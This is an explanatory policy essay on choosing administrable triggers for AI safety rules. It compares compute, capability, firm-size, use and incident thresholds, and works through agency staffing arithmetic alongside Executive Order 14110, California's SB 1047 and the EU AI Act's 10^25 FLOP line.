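# Choosing triggers for AI safety rules that a regulator can administer

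## What a trigger is, and what makes one administrable

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that require people who build or use artificial intelligence to guard against serious harm. A rule may require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for handling them, or tell the government when something has gone wrong. Few legislators want to impose these duties on every spam filter and translation tool, so each rule needs a trigger, the fact that brings a model, company, use or event under it. Enacted or proposed rules have used five kinds of fact as triggers: the amount of computation used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, the size of the company behind it, the field in which someone uses it, and whether an incident has occurred.

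How well each of these facts tracks danger matters a great deal, but even a fact that tracks it perfectly is useless to a regulator who cannot find it out. A trigger is administrable to the extent that an enforcing body can establish cheaply, quickly and consistently whether a given case meets it. An agency with a dozen staff and an agency with a thousand may reasonably want different triggers for the same danger.

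### The parts of a rule

In 1959 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting an airliner. The trigger was turning 60, and the obligation, meaning what a covered person must then do, was to stop flying for airlines. Age was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the agency's actual concern, the chance that a pilot's body or mind would fail in the air. Like most proxies, it was both over-inclusive, because it grounded healthy pilots of 62, and under-inclusive, because it let a 50-year-old with an undetected heart condition keep flying.

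Whether the rule covers a pilot and whether a covered pilot has obeyed it are separate questions that need different evidence. A birth certificate is evidence of coverage, and a flight roster is evidence of compliance. Similarly, an agency regulating AI may have to establish that a model is over some threshold, and then use quite different evidence to determine whether its developer ran the tests the law requires.

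Much of the dispute over AI triggers concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more compute have tended to be able to do more. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 30 days will perform about 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is a trigger set at a particular number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and Executive Order 14110, a US order since rescinded, set one at 10^26.

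### Precise rules and vague ones

Legal theory that bears on this choice comes from the legal scholar Colin Diver's 1983 paper, *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*. Responding to complaints that some agency rules were hopelessly vague and others far too rigid, Diver asked how precise a rule should be and split precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone in the relevant community accepts, accessible if people can apply it to a concrete case without excessive effort, and congruent if its results match the policy behind it.

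Diver's example was an agency that wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. The agency could require retirement at 60, a rule that is transparent and easy to apply but gives the wrong result for many individual pilots. It could ban anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk", which seems to match its purpose, but two examiners may interpret "unreasonable" differently. Or it could publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, which might sort pilots accurately but would take a lot of work to apply.

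Diver doubted that any fourth version escapes the trade-off. An exception for robust sixty-year-olds needs a definition of "robust", and the same problems come back with it. Requests for exceptions also eat up the hours that the simple rule saved. (The FAA kept that cost down by promptly denying every petition, without a hearing.)

Since no wording is best on all three qualities, Diver proposed comparing the total social cost of each version, based on how many people comply, how many cases the rule wrongly covers or misses, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply. The weight of each factor depends on the setting. The cost of applying a rule matters more when an agency has a heavy caseload, and Diver observed that such agencies tend to adopt the most transparent rules. Of four agencies whose penalty standards Diver had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had both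 the largest caseload and the clearest standard.

At the other extreme, the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters US national banks, judged applications on loose factors such as the proposed bank's earning prospects and the community's needs. The office received about 120 formal applications a year during the 1970s. Senate staff complained that this approach exposed the process to charges of favouritism, and cited how often the office's own reviewers disagreed. Diver still thought the vagueness defensible, because the cases were few, one central office decided them informally, and a crude numerical test would have misjudged many local markets.

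In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the law and economics scholar Louis Kaplow explains why the choice between a rule and a standard depends on the number of cases. He distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, the legislature or agency does that work once, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, officials do it afterwards, case by case, and until then everyone subject to the law has to guess or pay a lawyer to guess. A rule therefore takes more work to write and less to use. If writing it takes R extra hours and it saves s hours in each case, it saves time overall once the number of cases exceeds R/s. Hypothetically, an agency that spends 6,000 extra hours on drafting to save 60 hours a case breaks even at the hundredth case. This assumes that the cases resemble one another and that the rule stays usable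 for at least a hundred of them, which is not a safe assumption for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

Frontier AI fits neither of Diver's examples well. Few companies train the most capable models, so the reasoning about bank charters would favour a flexible standard. But a charter decision took a field examination and several internal reviews, whereas a serious judgement about what a new model can do may occupy a team of specialists for weeks or months. Even a few such cases could be more than an office can handle.

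### What a threshold can measure

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) discuss the design of AI thresholds in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which followed the governor's request for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047. They define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and subjects whatever exceeds it to more scrutiny. They sort thresholds by what the quantity describes.

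| Level | Possible measure for AI | Existing rule in another field | When the fact is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US employers with at most 10 workers are exempt from some injury logs | At any time |
| Cost | Training compute | Permits for US plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | Before training, as an estimate |
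| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After development |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | After release |

The field in which people use a model belongs at the impact level. Incidents are not part of the scheme, and Bommasani and colleagues discuss them under reporting systems.

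Their default advice is to measure whatever the law is meant to affect. If the aim is to spare start-ups, headcount or revenue may do. If the aim is to prevent the misuse of a dangerous ability, test results are the natural choice. They add three practical criteria. Determination time is when the quantity can first be measured. It matters because developers cannot follow a rule about how to train a model if they learn only after release that the rule applied. Measurability covers how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. External verifiability is whether anyone outside the company can confirm the result.

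These criteria conflict with one another. Training compute meets the first one well because a developer estimates it in advance for its own budget, and there are fairly authoritative methods for counting it. To confirm the figure, though, an outsider may need to monitor the computers the developer uses. An outsider with access to the model can rerun a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do. But an evaluation can be run only once the model exists, and experts don't yet agree on which evaluations to trust.

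Bommasani and colleagues argue against generic thresholds of company size. Small firms can build influential models (they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek), and a headcount test would cover large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. They also advise against using training compute alone. They suggest that if legislators do use it, it may work best as an inexpensive first filter to identify developers for closer review. The filter's value depends on how much that review costs.

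### Putting staff hours into the choice

Diver's costs and the California criteria fit into one formal statement. Out of the available triggers, choose the trigger *t* that minimises

M(t) + B(t) + D(t), subject to N(t) × h(t) ≤ H.

M is the harm from dangerous cases the trigger misses, B is the burden on harmless cases it covers, and D is the cost of deciding coverage. N is the number of cases to decide in a year, h is the staff hours per case, and H is the hours available. N includes every case whose status is in doubt, even those that turn out to fall outside the rule. h is close to a measure Diver suggested, the average time people need to reach an answer under a given wording. H excludes the time for checking whether covered firms have met their obligations, though the same people may well do that work.

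The inequality adds a capacity limit to Diver's sum. In the sum, the cost of applying a rule is traded against the other costs, so an expensive trigger is acceptable if it is accurate enough. But an agency with a fixed staff can do only so much work in a year, however accurate the trigger is.

A hypothetical agency has 12 staff, each with 1,500 hours a year for coverage decisions, or 18,000 hours in total. If staff can confirm the trigger from a form and its supporting records in 40 hours, the agency can decide 450 cases a year. If the trigger requires a full evaluation of a model's abilities, which takes 3,000 hours, the agency can decide 6. Evaluating 30 models would take 90,000 hours, which is five years for this staff or one year for a staff of 60.

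The agency's shortage of hours leaves 24 models undecided in the first year, and the law's default determines what happens to them. If models stay outside the rule until the agency decides, all 24 are temporarily exempt, and a trigger that looked accurate on paper may miss more harm than a crude one. If developers must instead wait for a decision before release, all 24 models are delayed, including those that pose little risk, whose developers are burdened needlessly.

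A two-stage trigger does better with the same staff. The agency could spend 6,000 hours checking 150 forms, at 40 hours each, and the remaining 12,000 on full evaluations of the four models that look most worrying. This arithmetic supports using compute as a first filter, but only to the extent that the filter ranks models correctly, because a dangerous model with an unremarkable form never reaches the evaluators.

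Medical device regulation in the United States has a similar split. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016) describes two main routes to market for devices that need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One is a full application, with clinical studies to show that the device is safe and effective. The other is a lighter notification, the 510(k), which depends on a finding that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014), about 98% of reviewed devices take the lighter route.

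Even for a system this settled, a current figure for h is hard to find. An FDA official testified in 1987 that a 510(k) review took 20 hours on average. Shapiro (2015), in *Federal Courts Erroneously Continue to Claim that FDA Only Spends 20 Hours*, objected that courts were still relying on that number almost three decades later. A search had found no newer testimony, and the FDA responded to a freedom of information request by saying it had no relevant documents. Legislators who want to fit a trigger to an agency's capacity may have to estimate the hours themselves.

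### Stretching the hours

An agency that cannot hire can still loosen the constraint, with some loss of reliability. The method that takes the least work is self-classification, in which companies decide for themselves whether the rule covers them and tell the agency if it does. This cuts N to the number of declarations and can make h very small, but the agency does not examine companies that declare nothing. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York that left this decision to companies, and warn of "null compliance", in which firms file nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether a given firm broke the law or fell outside it.

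Tax records suggest that people report income much more accurately when someone else holds the same information. The US tax agency, the IRS, puts misreporting at 1% of income where a third party such as an employer both reports the payment and withholds tax from it. The figure is 6% where a third party reports but does not withhold, and 55% where there is little or no third-party reporting, as with many sole proprietors. IRS (2023) describes the same pattern as a consistent finding of its studies. The comparison is loose, since sole proprietors also differ from wage earners in other ways, but the gap is very wide. For training compute, the closest equivalent to an employer's wage report would be a record from the data centre's operator.

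Fees raise H instead. If each case brings in a fee f, and an hour of staff time costs w, then each case pays for f/w hours. Once f/w reaches h, fees cover the work on every case however large N grows, provided that the agency can find people to hire. Congress has used this method for medicines. In 2012, the Congressional Research Service notes, it renewed the fee programme for prescription drugs and created new ones for generic and biosimilar drugs. Fees put reliability at risk by making the agency depend on the firms that pay them. An agency that collects only from covered firms gains income by reading its trigger broadly, and one that depends on a few large payers has a reason not to offend them. Charging every firm that files, covered or not, would remove the first incentive but not the second.

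Outside auditors lower h, because agency staff read a report instead of doing the work behind it. The report's reliability depends heavily on who hires the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They found that auditors under this system routinely reported emissions just below the legal standard when true emissions were typically higher. For one group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and re-measured some of their readings.

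UChicago Urban Labs' *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary of the experiment, reports that auditors in the reformed group were 23 percentage points (80%) less likely to falsely report a plant's reading as within the standard. Their readings were 50–70% higher than those of auditors on the old terms, and the plants cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the reductions coming from the worst polluters. An auditor whom a developer hires to certify that a model falls below a threshold would face much the same temptation, although these audits concerned compliance rather than coverage. The remedy also reduces the saving, since somebody has to run the pool and repeat the measurements.

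### How firms get round a clear line

Even a plain numerical threshold may be open to gaming, which means changing the measured fact to stay outside a rule without reducing the risk. French labour law is a good test because many of its duties start at 50 employees, including setting up a works council and a health and safety committee and sharing profits with staff. French tax records show a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

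Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012, revised 2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, attribute that pattern to firms staying small to avoid the duties. From the shape of the distribution, they estimate that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, given that a high minimum wage and strong unions limit how far French wages can fall in response. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3%.

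The headcount in the tax records is whatever the employer declares. Social security records list each employee individually, and errors in them can bring heavy fines (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*). Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated each firm's headcount from the social security data, using the tax form's own definition, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Many firms had grown past 49 employees but continued to declare 49.

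The pattern of under-reporting is hard to explain as careless counting. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to about 70% around the threshold. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms that actually had 50, under-reporting by exactly two jumped among firms that had 51, and so on, with traces of the pattern still visible more than 20 employees above the threshold.

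The false numbers also helped firms avoid the works council requirement. The share of firms with a works council, or at least a recent attempt to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% where declared size reached 50, but did not jump where actual size, in full-time equivalents, reached 50. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalents had sent the authorities no election report.

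Nobody checked the declared headcount because officials had little use for it. It did not normally affect the firm's tax bill, so tax inspectors gave it little attention. The labour code used a different count, full-time equivalents over at least 12 months in the previous three years. Neither individual workers nor an outside union could get the contract details needed to calculate it exactly. The declared headcount was often the only figure the public could see, and it became the trigger in practice.

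The two groups of economists still differ on how much the duties hold back real growth. Garicano and colleagues had also tried social security data and reported similar estimates. Those estimates rest mainly on the lower number of firms at every size above 50, and less on the spike. Askenazy and colleagues suspect that the true cost is smaller, because earlier estimates relied on the assumption that firms above the line obeyed the law. The evidence on misreporting from the steps seems strong whichever group is right about growth.

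In Diver's terms, the French threshold was transparent but not accessible. Everyone understood the number 50, but hardly anyone outside a firm could work out whether the firm had reached it. Another branch of the state already held payroll records that would have settled most cases, though they leave out agency temps, and employers had good reason to keep those records accurate. Labour inspectors could have checked firms' declared size against them in little time per case.

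## The first US compute lines: Executive Order 14110 and California's vetoed SB 1047

Like the French duties that begin at 50 employees, the first compute thresholds in US rules depended on a figure that each company would calculate itself. President Biden introduced them on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI that included a short part on the developers of the largest models.

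### What the order asked of companies

That part concerned "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. Taken alone, this definition is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because an official applying it would have to test a model and also judge what others could modify it to do.

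Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting, and supplied thresholds to use until then. A company had to report if it had trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins. The owner of a computing cluster had to report it if the machines were in one data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

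The cluster line gave officials a partial check on the model line. At full speed, a cluster at the cluster line performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. At 40% of full speed, it takes 29 days. A list of cluster owners therefore also showed who could cross the model line within about a month, and a cluster is harder to hide than a training log. The check was only partial because a smaller cluster could also cross the model line by running for longer.

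Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Developers had only to report this information and did not need permission to train or release a model. The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support national defence, and this may be why the duties stopped at reporting.

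Biden also directed Commerce to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report large training runs by foreign customers. Third-party reporting like this makes wages easy to tax, but the rules would have left out American customers.

### A handful of officials

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administered the order's reporting requirements. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024), with quarterly reports on the past three months and on plans for the next six. A company that dropped below the line would have to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new. Less than a year after the order, the Bureau was also proposing to adjust its conditions by counting only clusters with networks of at least 300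 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

The Bureau expected 15 companies to cross the thresholds and estimated their combined paperwork at 5,000 hours a year, an average of 333 hours per company. The trade association CCIA (2024) objected that this average was far too low. It added that quarterly filing would leave the Bureau with a large amount of material to review quickly, and it asked for a consistent method of counting compute.

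Those 5,000 hours are the companies' time, but they allow a rough guess at the Bureau's. Fifteen companies filing four times a year would send 60 reports. At 40 hours a report, the hypothetical figure used earlier for checking a form, the Bureau would need 2,400 hours, or less than two people working 1,500 hours each. If officials spent as long reading the reports as the companies spent preparing them, it would need three or four people. A full evaluation of one model from each company, at the 3,000 hours assumed earlier, would take 30 people. None of these figures includes time spent looking for companies that should have reported and didn't.

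The general compute line covered almost no models at first. Heim and Koessler (2024) noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The biological line was more troublesome. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointed out that the biological model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded the 10^23 line sixfold without appearing much riskier than earlier models. Because the order used the word "primarily", a developer could also easily avoid this line by keeping biological sequences to just under half of the training data. The model would then face the general line, which was a thousand times higher. To detect this, an official would need to see what the training data contained, which a cloud provider's record of computer use doesn't show.

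President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, about four months after the Bureau proposed its reporting system.

### SB 1047 from draft to draft

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024, used the same 10^26 figure but attached much heavier duties to it. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, before training a model, developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

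An early draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that one could reasonably expect to perform about as well with fewer, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The second criterion addressed the main objection to compute thresholds, which is that better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. But it also removed much of the threshold's usefulness, because a developer far below 10^26 could no longer rule itself out by arithmetic. It would have to predict its model's performance, choose tests to compare it with a larger model, and risk the state disagreeing about what counted as "similar".

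By July 2024, the bill no longer covered models on the basis of similar performance. The law firm Orrick (2024) quotes a version in which a covered model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million, at average cloud prices when training began. The change was most likely meant to reassure smaller developers. Responding to "misconception" about the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stressed that the bill covered only models above $100 million, and that only the legislature could change that sum. The committee could not have given that assurance about the earlier version, which also covered any model of similar performance.

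Pricing the run at market rates was sensible, since a company that owns its chips or has a discount from a cloud provider could otherwise report a lower cost. But the cost line would also have exempted some runs above 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, on the optimistic assumption that a leading Nvidia chip rents for $1.80 an hour. At that price, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. They also cite evidence that the compute a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so the amount of compute outside the law would have grown at the same rate without anyone deciding that it should.

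SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. A company that modified someone else's covered model would have become responsible for a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, the figure Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* gives for the final bill, and spent at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The state would therefore not have had to oversee thousands of small modifications. The threshold would probably have caught hardly anyone, because fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute of the original training, according to Heim and Koessler, and 3 × 10^25 is 30% of 10^26.

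The final bill also provided for a smaller regulator. Earlier drafts created a Frontier Model Division, a dedicated state office to oversee developers. The final bill replaced it with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the state's Government Operations Agency, and left enforcement to lawsuits by the Attorney General. The board's guidance on preventing risk would not have been binding, as thezvi notes. Each company would have decided first whether the law covered its model, and a court would have decided if the Attorney General disagreed. With so few staff to administer the law, a trigger that a judge could check against invoices and training records was helpful.

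Under the federal order, the Commerce Secretary could redefine all the conditions after consulting four other senior officials. California's bill split that power. The Government Operations Agency was to issue new compute thresholds by January 2027, with the board's approval, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. Only the legislature could change the $100 million figure. Because a model had to exceed both thresholds to be covered, the agency could have exempted some models by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would never have brought in a model that cost $90 million.

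### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe and that developers should have safety protocols, but he objected to the bill's trigger. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he described the choice as either setting a threshold based on cost and computations or evaluating a system's actual risks, whatever its size.

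Governor Newsom objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill put strict duties on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

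In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, since any proxy can fail in both directions at once, as the pilots' age limit did. Wiener's stronger complaint was that the governor's office had not raised these points while there was time to amend the bill.

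Newsom did not explain how a state would evaluate the actual risks of every model, or who would do it. He mentioned guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was still developing in 2024.

### The case against compute

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, had argued in more detail that July that the link between compute and risk was too unstable to support a fixed threshold. Better data, better training methods and new model designs let developers get better performance from the same amount of compute. On a public leaderboard of language models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

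These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they seem, because they count parameters. Training compute also depends on how much data the model processes, so a small model trained on a huge amount of text can use more compute than a large one trained on less. None of these models was near 10^26 operations, either. But the comparisons do show that a newer model can overtake a much bigger one within a couple of years, which is a problem for a threshold fixed in law.

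A second criticism was that training compute doesn't capture what happens after training. Developers can let a model work through a problem step by step, generate many answers and pick the best, or look things up. Heim and Koessler, citing the same research as Hooker, put the gain from such enhancements at up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute. At the top of that range, an enhanced model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could match an unenhanced one trained with 10^26. Hooker added that someone could paste sensitive biological material into a model that accepts long documents. Counting training compute also treats a model with extensive safety training the same as one with none.

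Hooker doubted that anyone could say where to put the threshold, even with a stable link. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text falls as compute grows. They are much worse at forecasting when a particular ability will appear, and many of their formulas are based on fewer than 100 models. Hooker found that none of the policies justified choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over another figure. The policies also didn't specify how to count operations for systems that combine several models, so developers can choose the count that suits them.

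Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version for policymakers, adds that regulators and company safety teams have less time for harms already happening if a threshold draws their scrutiny to large models that turn out to be harmless. As a developer that such rules might one day cover, Cohere had an interest in the outcome, but the paper grants that compute thresholds have some merit.

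Hooker proposed a moving threshold instead. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10%. This would make the number of models under scrutiny predictable and give new safety institutes steady practice. But someone would have to score every model in the ranking. If there were 400, they would have to score all of them to find the 20 in the top 5%. A developer would also learn its model's rank only after training it. Hooker conceded that a compute count doesn't vary with the hardware, and that the few cloud companies that run most training could help to establish it.

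### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, agreed with much of this. In their account, compute tracks a model's average error, which tracks its abilities, which track its risk. None of these links is tight, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defended using it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Decisions about which safeguards a model needs should rest mainly on tests and risk assessments.

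They argued that the alternatives are worse for that job. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they said that compute is known early and easy to count. They also argued that a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data, and that a high threshold spares start-ups and universities because compute costs money. A regulator learns more from capability tests, but the tests are expensive, and failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

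From this they concluded that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. A false alarm is tolerable if the company only has to file a form and run some tests, but not if it has to withhold a product. The federal order fits this principle well.

Heim and Koessler also claimed that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. If so, a firm that stays under the threshold has reduced the risk. But developers can change their methods, and the newsletter Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued that a threshold gives them one more reason to find ways of using less compute. Heim and Koessler regard better methods as ordinary progress, not evasion. That is a fair description of motive, but the regulator has the same problem either way if the threshold no longer catches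 dangerous models. Developers can also simply misreport, as the French firms did. A cloud provider's records protect against this, but a company that trains on its own machines has no cloud provider.

Heim and Koessler answered that enhancements after training improve large models too, often by more, so the models trained with the most compute should stay ahead. They expected any weakening of the link between training compute and capability to be gradual, though *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and other later work has since given reason to doubt this. Their answer works if the aim is to watch whichever models are most capable at the time, but less well if the danger lies at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations that could do that would be dangerous even if larger models could do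 more. To allow for this, Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators might set the compute threshold about ten times lower than today's models would justify.

### Does the veto answer the filter argument?

Newsom treated compute and actual risk as rival triggers, but a two-stage scheme uses both. Compute determines which models to examine, and the results determine what to do about them. His complaint about basic functions then applies mostly to the second stage. If a large model proves harmless, its developer has lost only the cost of the examination. Heim and Koessler would also agree with him that rules on hiring or schooling should depend on how people use a system. But use is a poor guide to the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it only as a writing aid.

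SB 1047 used compute as more than a filter. Some of its duties applied before training, when nobody could yet have tested the model, and these included a means of shutting the model down as well as paperwork. Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. So the charge of being too strict has some force against SB 1047, but little against a filter that triggers only reports and tests.

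The complaint about small models does apply to the filter, because a dangerous model that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage sends a share *s* of the dangerous models to the second, and the second identifies a share *a* of those, the rule catches *s* × *a*, which can't exceed *s* however good the tests are. In 2024 there was a reasonable case that *s* was high for general-purpose models. As Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued, the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear first in such models. The case was much weaker for specialised models, such as those for biology, and Heim and Koessler themselves were unsure whether a compute line made sense for them.

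If a compute threshold misses models that the rules should cover, a legislature can lower it or add a second trigger while still using compute. SB 1047 was poorly suited to such changes because its agency could not have extended the rules to any model costing less than $100 million to train. Newsom wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology, so the cost threshold fixed in statute gave him a stronger argument against the bill than the ones he used.

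After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom sought advice from experts, including Bommasani and colleagues, who reached a position similar to Heim and Koessler's. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but applied its heavier duties only to companies with large revenues.

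## The EU's 10^25 line: counting training compute and checking the count

The EU's compute line is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American ones, and it works differently in law. Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, developers' heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). The developer, whom the Act calls the provider, must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

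### The presumption and the duty to notify

The legal trigger is capability. Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. To apply this directly, officials would have to test many models. Article 51(2) avoids most of that work by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

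Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, since developers allocate chips before then, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. A provider whose estimate is under the threshold must keep tracking the compute for as long as it develops the model. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

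Before publishing the guidelines, the Commission took advice from a pool of outside experts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote one of the resulting studies, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They considered when a provider can fairly be said to "know" that a model will cross the line. Estimates of training compute are very uncertain three to twelve months ahead, while the company is planning its data centres. The figure is exact once training has finished, but by then the regulator has lost the chance to prepare. They settled on the moment when the company commits chips to the training run, usually a few days to two weeks before it starts. Because the AI Office would then learn how big the model will be but almost nothing about what it can do, they also wanted a fuller submission after training.

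A provider can dispute the presumption when it notifies, for example with actual or forecast test results showing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. Unlike the US aviation agency with its age limit for pilots, the Commission can't refuse every request automatically. Before it rejects an argument, it must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. The Commission must then give reasons for its decision. A few disputes could take up a lot of staff time. But a provider's duties continue while the Commission decides, so starting a dispute doesn't delay them.

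All this applies only to general-purpose models, which the Commission identifies using a second, much lower compute threshold. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP just to transcribe speech meets this criterion but isn't general-purpose, because its abilities are too narrow. A weather model trained with the same compute doesn't meet the criterion, because it doesn't produce any of those outputs. Specialised biological models, which President Biden's order covered from 10^23 operations, would presumably fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models however much compute their training took.

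### Two ways to count

Erben and colleagues describe two methods of estimating training compute, and the Commission accepts both. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × H × L × U

N is the number of chips, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, L is the length of training in seconds, and U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, so U is typically between 20% and 60%. H depends on the number format, because chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A provider that assumes the wrong format will get a compute figure that is wrong by a factor of about two.

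The other method uses the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, P counts only those.

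Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published so much about it. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula ignores some of the extra work that long texts require. Most of Llama's training examples were about 8,000 tokens long, but around 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. When Erben and colleagues accounted for this and other details, they got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

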